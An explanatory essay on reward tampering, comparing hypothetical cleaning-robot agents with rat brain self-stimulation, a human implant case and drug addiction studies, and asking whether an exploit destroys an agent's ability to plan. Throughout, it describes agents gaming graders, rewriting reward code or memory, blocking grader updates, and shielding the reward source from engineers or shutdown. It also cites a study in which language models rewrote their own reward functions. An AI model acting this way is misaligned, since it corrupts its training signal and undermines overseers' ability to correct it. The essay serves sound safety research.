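# When reward tampering cripples an agent and when it leaves the agent capable

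## What reward tampering is, and how to tell whether an agent can still plan

Reward tampering occurs when an agent interferes with the process that produces its own reward. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. People and animals can have the same problem, because they also learn from reward and can sometimes get it without doing what normally earns it.

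An agent that tampers with its reward may or may not still be able to plan afterwards. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on risks from AI, describes two possible outcomes for an AI that sets its own reward to the maximum. The AI might simply stop doing anything, which could be harmless, or, if it is powerful, it might act to keep people from taking the reward away. The first outcome is a crippling failure, in which the exploit leaves the agent unable to plan, or planning only for the next reward. The second is a capacity-preserving failure, in which the agent plans as well as before but now plans in service of the exploit. Telling them apart requires a careful definition of tampering and an even more careful definition of planning.

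### An agent that learns from reward

A cleaning robot might have a sensor on its underside that registers dirt, and a small program that awards points for dirt that was there before the robot passed and is gone afterwards. Those points are the reward. The program is the grader, which means whatever assigns the reward or score. In other systems the grader is a set of tests, another model or a person. At each step the robot takes an action, such as driving forward or lowering its brush, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose that action. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy more exactly, as a mapping from everything the agent has done and observed so far to a probability for each possible next action.

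Rewards arrive at different times, so the robot needs a way to weigh points now against points later. The usual method multiplies a later reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

V = r0 + γr1 + γ²r2 + ...

V is the value of a course of action, r0 is the reward at the current step, r1 is the reward one step later, and so on. Suppose the robot can wipe a smudge now for 3 points, or spend two steps fetching a mop and then remove a stain worth 10. At γ = 0.5, the stain counts for 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 points, so the robot wipes the smudge. At γ = 0.9, the stain counts for 8.1 points, so the robot fetches the mop. A reward of r at every step forever has a value of r/(1 − γ), which is 2r at γ = 0.5 and 10r at γ = 0.9. The discount factor γ therefore determines the agent's horizon, or how far ahead it counts future reward.

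The formula describes what training pushes a policy towards. The finished policy can miss that target, for instance because it explored too little during training, and then the reward it seems to pursue differs from the reward it received. Leike and colleagues call this difference the reward-result gap.

### Gaming a grader and tampering with one

Suppose the robot learns to tip out its dust bag and vacuum up the same dust again. The sensor works and the program runs as written, so the robot keeps earning points. This is specification gaming, which means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend while the grader works as built. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a simulated cleaning task with a deliberate gap between the reward and the real aim, which makes it possible to measure exactly how a remedy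 changes that gap.

Tampering starts when the robot interferes with the sensor or the program. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use the term only for inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, excluding gaming. Leike and colleagues point out that a more accurate reward is in principle enough to stop gaming, while preventing tampering may require stronger protection of the software, the hardware and the human feedback behind the reward. They use "reward hacking" for both, though other writers use it for gaming alone.

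An agent can interfere with its reward at several points. The robot could tamper with the grader's inputs by moving a strip of dark tape over the lens and away again, so that the sensor records dirt appearing and then disappearing. It could rewrite the grader's program so that every pass earns 10 points, or leave the program alone and write the 10 directly into the memory cell that holds the reward. Setting the reward signal directly like this is called wireheading, a term that goes back to experiments with electrodes in rats' brains. If people update the grader from time to time, the robot could also block or forge the updates.

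The remaining target is the agent's own way of valuing outcomes. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* lists much the same points of attack, and one commenter there traces them to a common cause, which is that an agent that rates actions by the future reward signal will count its own interference as a gain. The commenter proposes that the agent instead score imagined futures by its present standard. A plan to break the camera would then score poorly because it leaves rubbish on the floor. Another commenter replies that the present standard might itself rate tampering highly.

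An agent of that design contains its standard and could in principle rewrite it. If a robot rewrote its standard so that every future got full marks, it would change the basis for its choices. A robot that instead writes 10s into a memory cell still prefers more points to fewer, so it has good reason to keep the cell safe.

These categories overlap. Everitt and colleagues also classify tampering with inputs as a kind of gaming, since the reward function works properly but receives false information. They use the designer's intentions to distinguish it from ordinary behaviour. A sensor's view is allowed to change as the robot turns, but putting tape on the lens takes the readings outside the intended range. A purely physical description of the event would not be enough to tell the two apart. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead distinguishes flawed rewards from environments with exploitable bugs,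 and describes this boundary as fuzzy too.

The word "tampering" also implies nothing about how competent the agent is afterwards. In one grid puzzle that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the highest-scoring agent first changes the settings so that it gets reward for rocks as well as diamonds, then collects both. They wrote in 2021 that existing agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. That has since changed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which language models rewrote their own reward functions, though in under one per cent of cases and after an artificial sequence of training tasks.

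### Tests of planning in animals and people

An agent can plan if it can choose actions for their expected results and change course when the results or the obstacles change. Psychologists have studied a similar ability for decades, which they call goal-directed action. Griffiths, Morris and Balleine (2014), in *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, divide it into knowing what an action causes and how much the subject currently values that outcome. An experimenter can change either one and watch what the subject does.

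Changing the valuation is called outcome devaluation. Balleine and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever and to pull a chain, one for sucrose and the other for food pellets. They then let the rats eat their fill of one food and offered both actions again. No food arrived during the test, so the rats could learn nothing new from it. The rats preferred the action that had earned the other food. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that act by habit and keep pressing a lever after experimenters have paired the pellet with sickness, even though they would refuse the pellet if offered it. He also reviews evidence that unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings can bring back goal-directed behaviour, so acting by habit during a test does not prove that a rat has lost the capacity for it.

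The other manipulation weakens the link between action and outcome. Balleine and Dickinson delivered one of the two foods just as often whether or not the rat worked for it, and the rats did less of the action that had earned that food. *Cortical glutamate and GABA are related to compulsive behaviour* describes a version for people. A key press wins 20 pence on 60 per cent of trials. Later the 20 pence also comes without a press, with a probability of 30 per cent and then 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, pressing gains nothing, and a person who keeps pressing at the old rate is not tracking whether the key affects the reward.

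Both manipulations are needed, because a subject can pass the devaluation test without working out the consequences of its actions afresh. It may have stored predictions of where its usual behaviour leads, called a successor representation, and need only attach new values to those outcomes. *Predictive representations* (2024) makes this point about the earlier devaluation studies, which in effect changed only the rewards. In simulations in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), agents with a successor representation adapted quickly to some new rewards but failed when the new reward was somewhere their old policy seldom went. Changing what the actions lead to is a harder test, and probably a more informative one for tampering.

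### Tests for machines

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a devaluation experiment for AI agents that no animal laboratory could run. The experimenter trains one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, sets the reward for one outcome to zero in a separate phase, and tests both copies without feedback. Any stable difference between the copies must come from their histories. Schulz and Scheuber also distinguish a change of ability (what a machine can do when the situation calls for it) from a change of disposition (what it does with its abilities intact). If a robot has stopped cleaning, the state of the floor doesn't show whether it has lost the skill or still has it and spends its time on the tape trick.

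Three further tests suit an agent that has already found an exploit. One is to put a new obstacle in its way. If an engineer locks the tape in a drawer, does the robot keep making the flicking motion without the tape, or find something else that will darken the lens? Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) ran a mild version of this test in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. Language models stacked simulated blocks, the tower collapsed at a preset height, and the researchers recorded whether the model rebuilt it.

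Another test is whether the agent gives up reward now for more later. Suppose the robot gets 1 point per step for honest cleaning, while opening the panel takes five steps without reward and then brings 10 points per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, cleaning is worth 2 points and opening the panel about 0.6, but at γ = 0.9 the values are 10 and about 59. Tampering that takes several unrewarded steps is therefore some evidence of a long horizon, unless the robot stumbled on it by accident and then repeated it.

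The last thing to check is whether the agent protects the source of its reward. A robot that steers away when an engineer reaches for the panel may be predicting that it will lose reward, or training may have left it with a reflex to avoid hands. Varying the threat helps distinguish the two, because a planner should also respond to a notice that the engineer is coming tomorrow.

It matters whether the agent is still learning during such tests. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent only if it would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse on ice, which has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chooses. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it 70 per cent of the time. If that probability falls to 0.1, going right finds the cheese only 30 per cent of the time,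 and a mouse that knows of the change goes left. By this standard, most trained policies are not agents because they are frozen after training, but the training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy. If a robot finds a new way around the drawer only after another week of training, this shows that the training process adapts, but shows little about the policy's own capacity.

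All of these tests can mislead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may fail consistently because the task is beyond it, whatever its goal, and recommends examining its internal representations as well. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that even agents built to plan with an explicit model of the world adapt poorly to local changes, because they are slow to correct the model. The experimental manipulation may also have failed. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, repeated a well-known experiment on human habits with 107 participants but made the devalued outcome cost money, whereas earlier studies had relied on participants being full. Apparent habits became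 much rarer, and they were more common among participants for whom the devaluation had been less effective. Some participants in the earlier studies who seemed to act out of habit probably still wanted the food.

Success can be too cheap as well. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that, on some behavioural measures, a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one in pursuit of cheese it cannot reach. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues try to take ability out of the comparison with a ratio:

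GD = (actual score − random score) / (score at full use of its abilities − random score)

They estimated the abilities by testing each part of a task separately. An agent scores 1 if it does its best, even if it is clumsy, and 0 if it acts at random, even if it is skilled. Most of the early-2025 models they tested scored below 1. The models measured a block's height carefully when that was the whole task, but carelessly when it was one step in building a tower. So a drop in performance does not necessarily mean that an agent has lost any ability.

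### Three ways an exploit can cripple

The simplest way tampering can cripple an agent is by letting its skills decay. If training continues while the robot plays with its tape, each update strengthens the trick without maintaining the robot's ability to clean. An agent's training history can also impair its ability to learn. Schulz and Scheuber cite agents that relied too heavily on their earliest experience and then learned the rest of their task worse than they should have, though those agents had not exploited anything. To detect decay, one removes the exploit, rewards real cleaning again, and compares the robot with a copy saved before the tampering began.

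In other cases the agent keeps its skills, but the immediate reward outweighs everything else. Suppose the robot can write itself 10 points a step and has enough charge for six more steps. A charging dock is six steps away, and once there it could keep writing points forever. At each step it can either write or drive. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying put is worth 19.7 and leaving for the dock is worth 0.3, so the robot stays and runs out of charge even though it knows exactly where the dock is. At γ = 0.9, staying is worth 46.9 and leaving is worth 53.1, so it drives to the dock. The exploit is the same in both cases, and only the discount factor determines whether the robot runs out of charge or recharges so that it can continue the exploit.

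The third way is for all options to come to look equally good. Suppose the robot has rewritten its own valuation so that every state of the world earns 10. At γ = 0.9 every action is then worth 100, so the robot has no basis for choosing between them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention this case in a footnote as an exception, because an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum everywhere has no reason to tamper with it. By the same arithmetic, it has no reason to recharge or avoid the engineer. If the robot is scored on the rewritten reward, its goal-directedness ratio is zero divided by zero, because random behaviour does as well as any other.

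The word "every" matters because if being switched off still counts as 0, that outcome remains worse than the rest. A robot with a long enough horizon then has a reason again to keep its battery charged and the engineer away.

This classification is a working tool, not an established one, and real cases can be mixed. A robot with a short horizon may first neglect its cleaning, then lose the skill too after months of further training on self-awarded points. Someone who tested it only at the end would find that it had lost the skill, but not that the problem began as neglect.

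## Rats and people who could stimulate their own brains

Wireheading takes its name from experiments that began in 1953. James Olds, a psychologist who had recently moved to McGill University in Montreal, meant to stimulate a region of a rat's midbrain involved in arousal. He had little experience of brain surgery, and the electrode ended up much further forward, as Norgren (2015) recounts in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*. Olds put the rat on a table top and occasionally switched the current on, for a quarter of a second at a time according to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of him (2024). The rat kept returning to where it had last received a shock. When Olds began stimulating it in a different part of the table, the rat came to prefer that part instead.

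Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, built a box with a lever. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that rats would press the lever to receive electric current at certain brain sites, without food or water as a reward.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often rats pressed a pedal with and without rewarding current. When the pedal did nothing, rats still stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour because it lay in front of the box's only opening. After that they pressed it five times an hour or less. When a press delivered rewarding current, they pressed 200 or more times in the first hour, with the number above 200 depending on the position of the electrode.

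| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Midbrain | up to 7,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | often about 5,000 |
| Preoptic area, just in front of the hypothalamus | up to about 3,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |

The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that helps to regulate hunger, thirst and sexual behaviour. Electrical stimulation there can be rewarding, but in much of the rest of the brain it is not. In an early sample of 76 electrodes in rats, current at 36 sites made the animals seek more stimulation, current at 11 made them avoid it, and current at the other 29 did neither.

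Rats that had an hour a day with the pedal kept up the same rate for months. Olds also left some of them in the box for 48 hours. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain didn't keep up their hourly rate over a full day. One that pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session pressed only about 1,000 times when it had the whole day.

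### The starvation experiments

A contributor to Skeptics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for checking claims, went back to the 1954 work and concluded that Olds and Milner's rats did not starve, because the experimenters took them out of the apparatus first. In popular retellings, the rats pressed until they starved to death.

The story fits a later experiment better. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) let hungry rats press for food or brain stimulation for a limited time each day. Ten of the rats had electrodes aimed at the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus. Others had electrodes in the septal area, further forward. All the septal rats and four of the ten hypothalamic rats kept their weight. The other six spent most of the session stimulating themselves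 and almost ignored the food. The abstract, as quoted on Skeptics Stack Exchange, puts "self-starved" in quotation marks but calls the four hypothalamic rats that kept their weight "surviving", which suggests that the six died.

Small differences in electrode position seem to have determined which rats starved. The six that starved had electrodes well inside the medial forebrain bundle, while the four survivors had theirs further to the side. Spies published a similar study of hungry rats in the same journal that year. Panksepp (1967) discussed both studies in *A study of relations between intracranial self-stimulation and operant behavior*. He accepted that rats allowed to stimulate themselves at mealtimes could in effect starve, but stressed that this depended on which part of the brain the current reached.

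Whether the rats starved also depended on the feeding schedule. Shizgal writes in *Brain Stimulation Reward* that the starving rats could get food only in the chamber where they could also get stimulation. A rat with food in its home cage can skip a meal and eat later, but Routtenberg and Lindy's rats missed a whole day's food if they spent a session on stimulation.

Rats can starve under similar schedules without an electrode. An answer on Skeptics Stack Exchange quotes a passage about the psychologist Robert Bolles's 1967 review of experiments on food deprivation and running. In many of those experiments, rats had an exercise wheel and restricted food, and a surprisingly large share of them died, which the experimenters often mentioned only in a footnote. Since wheel running involves no reward tampering, part of the danger in the 1965 experiment probably came from the short feeding time,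 which left the rats little time for any strong competing activity.

### How the current competes with food

In choice experiments, rats treat brain stimulation like a very attractive food. Shizgal reports that they trade food or water for current to the medial forebrain bundle as readily as for more food or water, and that the current's effect adds to that of a sweet or salty drink. Experimenters have also offered thirsty rats one lever for water and another for stimulation of the hypothalamus. The rats ignored the water at the most effective current, but they were still comparing the two rewards, because they switched to water when the experimenters turned the current down or sweetened the water.

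Unlike food, electrical stimulation never fills the stomach. Panksepp tried to remove this difference by fitting four rats with stomach tubes as well as electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus. Every press brought current, and every fifth press also pumped about 0.065 millilitres of water, milk or sugar solution into the stomach. Two of the rats began to take breaks as their stomachs filled, but the other two did not. One of these was still pressing after 59 millilitres of sugar solution, when its weight had risen by 21 per cent. Panksepp ended the session to try to save it but found it dead the next morning. This rat died with a full stomach, so a preference for stimulation over food can't be the whole explanation. In some animals, the body's usual signals to stop had little effect on pressing.

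Hunger can even make a rat press the lever more. Olds tested rats hungry and full on alternate days, and at a low current one rat pressed 200 per cent more when hungry. In *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), Margules and Olds studied sites where current makes a rat eat. Every rat that ate in response to the current also stimulated itself at a high rate, and food deprivation often raised that rate considerably. A rat that skips a meal to stimulate such a site may therefore want to press even more at the next meal.

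Newer experiments use light instead of electric current. Researchers add a light-sensitive protein to one type of nerve cell, then switch on only those cells through an optical fibre. *Optogenetic Activation of a Lateral Hypothalamic-Ventral Tegmental Drive-Reward Pathway* describes rats that would work for light on a pathway from the hypothalamus to the midbrain, and that also ate when the light came on. They pushed cardboard aside to reach food pellets, and their eating responded to the four or five grams they had already eaten, which looks like ordinary hunger. But Urstadt and Berridge (2020), in *Optogenetic mapping of feeding and self-stimulation within the lateral hypothalamus*, found a part of the hypothalamus where light at first made rats eat a lot and stimulate themselves only mildly. After repeated exposure, the same rats stimulated themselves more and ate less.

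### Mazes, obstacles and delays

Olds at first thought a rat in a small box might be pressing the pedal out of "some sort of compulsion". To test this, he put the pedal at the end of a maze. After each stimulation, the goal box became the start box and the rat had to run the maze again. Hungry rats that ran for stimulation learned almost as quickly as hungry rats that ran for food, and by the end they ran just as fast.

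The first runs of each day are the most useful evidence because the rats had not yet received any current that day. These runs took more than 100 seconds on average on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. So the rats were heading for a reward they had last received the day before. But Panksepp notes that in Olds's earlier work, rats that ran for current were slower on the first run of a day than on the last run of the day before, while rats that ran for food were not. A recent dose of current evidently made the rats keener, though they could find their way without one.

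Rats also accepted pain and effort to stimulate their brains. In Olds's obstruction box, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to a second lever for three more. Olds increased the shock to the feet until the rat stopped crossing. Well-fed rats working for stimulation tolerated far stronger shocks than rats working for food after 24 hours without it. Each rat did eventually stop, as one would expect if it was weighing the shock against the stimulation. In later work that Shizgal describes, rats galloped up a sloping runway and jumped hurdles to reach the lever.

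Shizgal adds that if an obstacle blocks the way to the lever, the rat looks for another route. A rat that had learned only a fixed series of movements would be stuck there. This is similar to the test of locking away the robot's tape.

Panksepp summarises 1965 experiments by Pliskoff, Wright and Hawkins in which rats pressed one lever to bring out a second, which delivered the current. Rats would press the first lever 200 times to get the second. They also learned a schedule on which a press counted only if at least three minutes had passed since the previous one. Such waiting is difficult to teach when a single lever delivers the current directly, but Panksepp points out that rats with little hunger also fail to learn it for food. These results put the rats' time horizon at minutes at least, longer than frantic pressing would suggest but much shorter than the days it takes to starve.

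Panksepp thought that some of the strange features of self-stimulation came from how quickly the reward arrives. Rats working for current learn within a minute or two and often give up almost as soon as the current stops. He found much the same pattern in rats that received liquid food through a tube into the mouth. It is therefore risky to treat either feature as a sign that current has damaged their ability to plan.

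Stein and Ray (1959) let two rats control the current that stimulated their brains. Neither rat kept raising it, whereas a rat that simply pushed its reward signal as high as possible would have. Each press on either of two levers delivered the same brief train of pulses, but one lever also raised the current slightly for the next press and the other lowered it. By switching between levers, one rat kept the current within fairly narrow bounds for 240 minutes and the other for 360, with a five-minute pause in stimulation after every five minutes.

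The two rats were aiming for a particular level of current. They may still have been maximising something. A stronger current spreads further from the electrode tip, and Olds found that in parts of the hypothalamus it then reaches cells whose stimulation is unpleasant. Holding a level also takes little foresight, since a thermostat can do it. But at least in these two animals, the reward did not set off a runaway loop.

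### Light on dopamine cells

Electric current excites every kind of cell near the electrode, so it is hard to know what the rat is working for. Light can be limited to cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, trained eight mice to press a lever to get five seconds of light on such cells. The mice had no other reward and were not short of food. They pressed as much in a second hour as in the first.

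Rossi and colleagues then changed what the lever did, using between three and six of the mice for each test:

- When they swapped the working lever with the dummy, the mice changed their preference.
- When they raised the price from one press to three and then five, the mice pressed more, and the number of stimulations they earned stayed about the same. When the price kept rising by five presses after every stimulation, the mice soon pressed less.
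- When they disconnected the light, pressing dropped at once. It recovered when the light came back.
- When they gave the light every ten seconds to a mouse that left the lever alone, and made each press delay it by 15 seconds, all four mice in the test cut back.

The arrangement in which pressing delays the light is the strictest of these tests for habit, because a mouse that keeps pressing out of habit postpones the reward that pressing used to bring. But the mice had three daily sessions of this and were learning throughout. They also reduced their pressing more slowly than they did with no light at all. Rossi and colleagues have no firm explanation, though they suggest that the light itself may prompt some pressing, whatever turned it on. So the mice tracked the effect of their actions, but the reward may have interfered.

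In another test, the light stayed on for as long as a mouse held the lever down, yet over six sessions the mice held it for shorter and shorter times. Rossi and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that the light feels good from moment to moment. It could also mean that the mice wanted the light to start, or to stop, more than they wanted it to continue. In either case, the mice were not trying to maximise the total time that their dopamine cells were active.

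The most direct challenge to the idea that these animals plan comes from a theory of what dopamine does. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, whose proposal Shizgal reviews, suggested that a burst of dopamine signals a difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. In the notation of reinforcement learning this difference is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, and V is the predicted value of a situation. Learning adds a fraction of δ to V(now). Suppose the fraction is 0.1 and a pellet is worth 10, with nothing to follow. The predicted value climbs towards 10, δ shrinks towards zero, and learning stops. Now suppose that stimulation produces a δ of 10 directly, whatever the animal expected. Each press then adds 1 to the predicted value. After 11 presses the lever looks better than the pellet, and after 101 it looks ten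 times better, although it has delivered nothing of use. Shizgal describes the rat in this account as the victim of a "hallucination of value".

Shizgal points out that rats still prefer stronger stimulation even after long experience. The theory alone predicts that the lever's value should keep rising until it reaches some ceiling, and that weak stimulation should eventually get there too. The theory might still hold if electric current reaches dopamine cells indirectly, through other cells, so that the rat's own prediction can cancel part of the burst. Stimulating the dopamine cells themselves with light is a better test, because that burst should be much harder to cancel.

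In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* (2024), Millard, Hoang and colleagues used light to stimulate animals' dopamine neurons. At twenty pulses a second, which roughly imitates a natural prediction error, the animals kept working only when every response produced stimulation, and the cues that came before it gained no value. At fifty pulses a second, the animals stimulated themselves vigorously and treated the stimulation as a specific reward. This fits planning better than it fits a hallucination of value, because an animal that has a specific reward in mind can look for other ways to get it, as Shizgal's rats did when something blocked their path.

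Punishment deters some animals from stimulating their own brains but not others. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, mice could press for light that stimulated their dopamine cells, but every third stimulation came with a mild shock to the feet. Some mice soon gave up and others carried on. The two groups had been willing to make about the same number of presses for the light, so a stronger appetite does not obviously explain the difference. In *Lateral Hypothalamic GABAergic Neurons Encode and Potentiate Sucrose's Palatability*, by contrast, mice could stimulate a group of cells in the hypothalamus, but they did so no more than untreated mice once an unavoidable puff of air came with the light.

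One experiment counts more clearly against intact planning. The blog essay *The Erotic Button* describes rats that received light in a reward-related part of the brain whenever they came within two centimetres of a rod that gave electric shocks. Rats normally bury such a rod in bedding. These rats touched it repeatedly, and some chewed it, but they ignored a lever that delivered the light without a shock. A rat planning to get the light would have used the lever. It seems more likely that the light made the rod itself attractive. Once the light stopped, the rats buried the rod as other rats do, so the problem with their choices was temporary.

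### What the starving rats had lost

The starvation experiments are poor evidence that stimulation destroys the capacity to plan, given the results from the mazes and blocked paths. Rats working for current could learn a route, remember it overnight, find another when it was blocked, and make 200 presses before receiving any current. The six rats that starved did not take these tests, so the inference is indirect. But they had food within reach, and other rats on the same schedule ate enough of it to maintain their weight. The simplest explanation is that the six preferred the current to the food.

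The rats still chose badly, even if stimulation was all that mattered. A rat that wanted as much stimulation as possible over its whole life would stop to eat, because it has to stay alive to keep pressing. The rats showed the same failure of horizon as the robot that stayed put until its battery ran out, giving up a long run of reward for a short one.

Rats probably never eat because they foresee starvation. Hunger makes food attractive now, and ordinarily that is enough to keep them fed without looking further ahead. Stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle was more attractive than food, and at some sites hunger would have made it even more so. The rats had probably always had a short horizon, but it became fatal only when this reward was combined with a schedule that left little time for eating. Rats with the electrode in the septal area, or a little to the side in the hypothalamus,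 did not starve on the same schedule.

### People with electrodes

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, was among the first to let people stimulate their own brains. In an experiment his group published in 1963, a 35-year-old man had electrodes in eight brain structures. According to *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"*, he had a lever and a button, each connected to one electrode, and the researchers kept changing the connections and the strength of the current. Heath reported on two patients the same year in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*. He found that people would stimulate some sites at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

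This is a useful warning about the rats, because nobody can ask them why they pressed the lever. Patients in early studies often described pleasure, but Shizgal notes that some researchers dispute how to interpret their reports. We can also learn little about planning from these sessions, since the experimenters decided what the lever did and when the patient could use it.

The woman whom Portenoy and colleagues described in *Pain* in 1986 had far more control. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report at length. She was 48 and had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. Soon after the operation she noticed that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations, which were strongest when she left the device at 75 per cent of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength. At her worst she did this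 all day. She neglected washing and her family, and developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial. She continued even though full-strength stimulation brought on episodes of abnormal heart rhythm.

She also frequently tampered with the device to try to make it stronger. The dial let her set her own reward up to a limit, and she was trying to raise that limit. The quotation doesn't include what she did to the device or whether it worked. But trying to get past a limit is more than repeating a rewarded movement, and it suggests that she could still look for new ways to reach the same goal.

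At other times she begged to have her access to the stimulator limited. The Erotic Button adds that she asked her family, and that they took the device away. Each time, she demanded it back after a short break. To ask for limits, she had to predict what she would do if she kept the device and see that someone else could prevent it. The rats had no comparable way to protect themselves. She used her ability to look ahead both to limit the stimulation and to get it back, and her plan failed because the people who held the device gave in to her later demands.

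Not everyone with such an implant ends up this way. Mind Hacks also mentions a man in a 2005 report who got a "morphine like" sensation from switching his Parkinson's disease electrode on and off. He became fond of it, but the account mentions no neglect or collapse.

Pleasure doesn't seem to explain the woman's behaviour well. The stimulation never brought her to orgasm, and The Erotic Button reports that she described it as "pleasant discomfort". Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist who distinguishes wanting a reward from liking it, told the blog's author that nobody would sign up for an electrode based on her description. If he is right that wanting and liking can occur separately, a person can plan hard to get a reward they barely enjoy.

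She also showed signs of a decline that the rats in the mazes did not. According to a passage quoted in Mind Hacks, her compulsive use became associated with attacks of anxiety and "virtually complete inactivity" in the last two years before the report. The Erotic Button reports that her overall IQ was 99 both before and shortly after the operation, but 11 points lower three years later. Her memory score fell from about 96 to 64, though it rose to 73 while the stimulator was on. These figures are second-hand. The stimulation may not have caused the decline, because she had taken methadone for severe pain and had a history of alcohol abuse. If it did, her case combined neglect with some loss of ability, though she could still demand the device back.

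## Drug addiction: planning kept, shortened or lost

Addictive drugs act chemically on the brain's reward circuits, whereas Olds and later researchers used electric current or light. Cocaine, for example, raises dopamine there regardless of what the user has just been doing. Everitt (2014) writes in *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories* that researchers generally attribute the rewarding effects of drugs to dopamine in and around the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain. They still dispute whether this explains all the rewarding effects of every drug.

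Getting a drug usually takes more planning than pressing a pedal. Someone addicted to heroin has to find money and a seller, often every day. Some researchers think drug seeking begins as a choice and turns into a habit the person can no longer control, which would make addiction partly a crippling failure. Others think it remains a choice, made by someone who values the drug very highly. In that case, the person can still plan, and uses that ability to get the drug.

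### From choice to habit

Everitt developed the habit account with Trevor Robbins, David Belin and others. They propose that a user at first seeks the drug because the user expects and wants it, but that each repetition also strengthens a direct link between the surroundings and seeking the drug. Eventually the seeking becomes what Everitt describes as a "must do" in place of a "must have", and a cue such as a familiar bar can trigger it without any thought of the drug's current value.

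The main test in rats uses two levers. Pressing the seeking lever brings out the taking lever, and pressing the taking lever delivers cocaine into a vein. Researchers can stop the taking lever from delivering cocaine and then see whether the rat still presses the seeking lever. Rats with a little training pressed it less, while rats with long training kept pressing. But when researchers temporarily switched off the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, the highly trained rats cut back too. Switching off this region had the same effect in rats that had pressed for alcohol for eight weeks.

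These results are good evidence that drug habits exist. They also show that an animal with a habit can still know what a lever does, even when it doesn't act on that knowledge. If long training had destroyed the knowledge, switching off another part of the brain could not have restored it.

Everitt distinguishes habit from addiction. Rats also form habits for food, though apparently more slowly than for alcohol or oral cocaine. On his account, the trouble starts when the animal cannot regain control of a habit that has become harmful. To test for this, his group changed the two-lever task so that half of the seeking attempts led to a mild foot shock and no access to cocaine. All the rats with a short history of cocaine use stopped seeking, but about 20 per cent of those with a long history carried on.

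In a later experiment that Everitt describes, Chen and colleagues used light to control the prelimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Activating it made the persistent rats seek less cocaine. Inhibiting it made the rats that had stopped start seeking again despite the shocks. So the rats that stopped seem to have been holding themselves back, and the persistent rats could still do so when this region was activated.

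A rat might also put up with shocks simply because it wants cocaine badly. *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* (Jones, Paladino and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured habit and persistence in the same 54 animals. Each rat got its usual fill of cocaine before one seeking test and none before another. Rats that pressed almost as much when full as when they had had none counted as habitual. Then, for four days, a third of the trials brought a shock, though cocaine remained available. Once the rats had recovered, the researchers repeated the test for habit.

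Rats that persisted despite the shocks tended to be habitual afterwards. Among the males, even the rats that were deterred by the shocks had been habitual at first, but they became goal-directed. This would be expected if punishment normally makes a rat reconsider its behavior and the persistent rats failed to do so. Persistence correlated moderately with later habit (0.43 in females and 0.35 in males), though the correlation in males fell just short of statistical significance.

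The findings also limit how much habit can explain. How habitual a rat was before the shocks didn't predict whether it would persist through them, and some persistent rats were goal-directed afterwards. Rats working for food showed a similar pattern, and males put up with shocks for food more than for cocaine, so inflexible habits are not peculiar to drugs. Jones and colleagues also mention experiments in which the animals and people who persisted had mostly failed to learn that their own actions caused the punishment. A rat that hasn't learned this would have no reason to stop, even if it could plan perfectly well.

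### A new puzzle every day

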